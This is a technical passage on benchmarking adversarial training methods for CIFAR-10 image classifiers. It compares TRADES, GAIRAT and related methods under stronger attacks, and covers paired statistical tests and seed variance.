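Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. Standard PGD training uses only the altered image, where the cross-entropy is 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.22 for the clean image plus λ times 0.09 for the difference between the two predictions, which comes to 0.77 if λ is 6. If the probability were 0.4 on both images, the second term would be zero, because the prediction is stable even though it is wrong. A larger λ therefore puts more weight on stable predictions relative to correct ones.

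Standard PGD training does about as well as TRADES when both stop early. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack for the published TRADES network, 9 points more than for the CIFAR-10 challenge network of Mądry and colleagues, which used standard PGD training. But the TRADES code stops one epoch after cutting the learning rate, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped standard PGD training early, using the architecture and 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, it scored 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES.

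That seems to show that TRADES has no advantage, but Rice and colleagues had equalised the stopping and not the weight decay. They used 0.0005 for standard training, while the TRADES code used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues trained both losses at both values and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Weight decay | Standard PGD | TRADES | Lead of TRADES, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
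| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |

TRADES leads in both rows, but standard training leads by 1.25 points if each method keeps the weight decay its proponents use. Pang and colleagues say that the higher weight decay adds about 4 points to TRADES, but the gains in their tables range from 2.0 to 3.8.

The 9-point gap between the published networks shrinks to about 2 points under equal conditions. TRADES still leads, but its clean accuracy at the higher weight decay was 84.04%, about 2 points below standard training. It is therefore the better method only for someone who values a point of robustness at least as much as a point of clean accuracy.

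### A lead that disappears under stronger attacks

Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained several methods on WRN-34-10, three times each. These are the mean accuracies on CIFAR-10 for four of them:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% | 20.86 |
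| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% | 6.00 |
| Standard PGD | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% | 3.52 |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% | 2.48 |

AutoAttack exactly reverses the order. MART resembles TRADES but applies its stability term mainly to images on which the network gives the true class a low probability. GAIRAT, the method with the largest drop, comes from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). It counts the PGD steps κ needed to fool the network on each training image and gives the image's loss a weight of

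w = ½ (1 + tanh(5(1 − 2κ/T)))

where T is the maximum number of steps. With T = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that falls after five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. GAIRAT then rescales the weights to average 1. The idea is to spend the network's limited capacity on images near the decision boundary, since those far from it are supposedly safe.

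Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT beat standard training under PGD-100 but fell well below it under the CW attack. They traced the problem to GAIRAT's use of PGD step counts to weight images. On one image, ordinary PGD stalled at step 14 and hadn't succeeded by step 50, while a version with momentum and better step sizes succeeded at step 15. GAIRAT would treat that image as safe and give it almost no weight. They proposed weighting images instead by the gap between the probability of the true class and that of the most probable other class, which doesn't depend on the path an attack takes.

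Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, removed the lead with one small change to PGD. They multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy:

| Method | PGD-20, as published | PGD-20, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the logits weakens the attack on the standard network, as expected from the earlier examples where large logits masked the gradient. But it strengthens the attack on GAIRAT by almost 10 points. If we use the worse result for each network, GAIRAT goes from 7 points ahead to nearly 3 behind.

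A likely explanation is that GAIRAT produces small logits, which leave the probabilities nearly equal. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.4 and two wrong classes have 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong classes then have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.29, so an attack using cross-entropy pushes the input almost equally towards both. If the logits are multiplied by 10, these probabilities become 0.11 and 0.04, and the attack concentrates on the more probable wrong class. The CW loss is designed to concentrate on that class. Xia and colleagues had observed the same problem in failed attacks on other networks.

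Running PGD for more steps does not expose GAIRAT's weakness. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small steps of ordinary PGD barely lowered its accuracy. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack.

The CW loss also lowers measured accuracy for standard training, though much less. On an 18-layer network, Pang and colleagues measured 52.31% under PGD-1000 with cross-entropy, 50.55% with the CW loss and 48.51% under AutoAttack. PGD-20 isn't good enough for ranking training methods, because the drop in accuracy between these attacks varies too much from method to method. In the results of Yang and colleagues, it ranges from 2.5 to 21 points.

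### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of the images a network might meet, so measured accuracy has a margin of error. For an accuracy a on n images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 1.0 percentage point on 10,000 images, 3.1 points on 1,000 and 6.9 points on 200. This margin accounts for the choice of test images but not for adversarial examples that the attack missed.

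When two networks face the same images, a paired comparison is much more precise than these margins suggest. Most images are easy for both networks or hard for both, and those say nothing about which is better. In this invented example, network A scores 52% and network B scores 51% on 10,000 images:

| | B correct under attack | B wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A correct under attack | 4,900 | 300 |
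| A wrong under attack | 200 | 4,600 |

If the two networks had been tested on separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.4 points, and a lead of 1 point could easily be due to chance. The paired comparison uses only the 500 images on which the networks disagree. If neither network were better, each should be right on about 250, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 500, or about 11. A was right on 300, more than four standard deviations above 250. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.6 to 1.4 points.

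This calculation is McNemar's test, and it takes seconds if the tester has saved a list of which images survived. On 1,000 images with the same proportions, A would be correct on 30 of the disagreements and B on 20, which is too small a difference to show that A is better. Papers that test on 1,000 images to save computation can therefore establish a lead of several percentage points, but rarely a lead of one.

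A significant result doesn't make up for a weak attack, since the same test under PGD-20 would have favoured GAIRAT overwhelmingly.

### Why training seeds matter

McNemar's test compares two networks, but a claim about training methods covers all the networks that each method might produce. These networks differ because the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images.

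The five TRADES runs by Pang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at ε = 8/255 and 0.24 at ε = 0.031. With a standard deviation of 0.24, two single runs of the same method would often differ by 0.3 points and occasionally by as much as 0.7. Pang and colleagues reported a new best result for CIFAR-10 without extra training data, and their mean on WRN-34-10 was 53.94%, against 53.74% for the previous leader. A lead of 0.2 points over a single published network is too small to support much of a conclusion about the methods, although the older network was twice as wide, which counts in favour of the retrained TRADES.

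Yang and colleagues give standard errors over their three runs. TRADES leads standard PGD training by 0.33 points under AutoAttack, with a standard error of about 0.16 on the difference. The lead is about twice its standard error, which would be just enough for statistical significance with many runs. With three runs per method, it has to be about three times its standard error, so this lead could still come from differences between random seeds.

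Their own method, ARoW, gives the TRADES stability term the most weight on images where the attack leaves the true class with a low probability. It scored 55.15%, 0.84 points more than TRADES. That difference is about five standard errors, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But ARoW's loss also includes label smoothing, which the TRADES loss doesn't, and label smoothing alone improved standard training by as much as 0.81 points in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the two methods with label smoothing in both would show how much of the gain comes from the new weighting.

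When methods perform similarly, three to five seeds per method, evaluated on the same 10,000 images, is a reasonable minimum. Single-step methods need more seeds because a run occasionally collapses completely.

### How much of the progress comes from scale

Leaderboards rank finished networks, which differ in architecture, data and training method. Of the deterministic CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 in 2020, the top three used extra images or pre-training on another dataset. The best network without either came from Rice and colleagues, who trained it with the standard PGD loss and early stopping. It reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack.

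The network at the top of the leaderboard before MeanSparse scores 73.71%, about 20 points more than that. We can't tell from the ranking alone exactly how much of the difference comes from scale and how much from method, but controlled experiments give a rough idea. Adding 500,000 images raised the best accuracy of an 18-layer network from 53.3% to 59.8% under PGD-10. Moving from 18 layers to WRN-34-10 added 3.7 points under AutoAttack, and doubling the width added another 1.1. Replacing the standard loss with TRADES added 1.6. These gains don't simply add up, and all date from 2020, but they suggest that data and network size account for more of the progress than new losses do.

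MeanSparse allows a cleaner comparison because the modified and original networks share the same data and training. Under the further attack described in the first section, the modified network scored 0.61 points lower, a difference of 61 images in 10,000. By McNemar's test, this difference would be significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 970 images, and checking that requires the results for each image.
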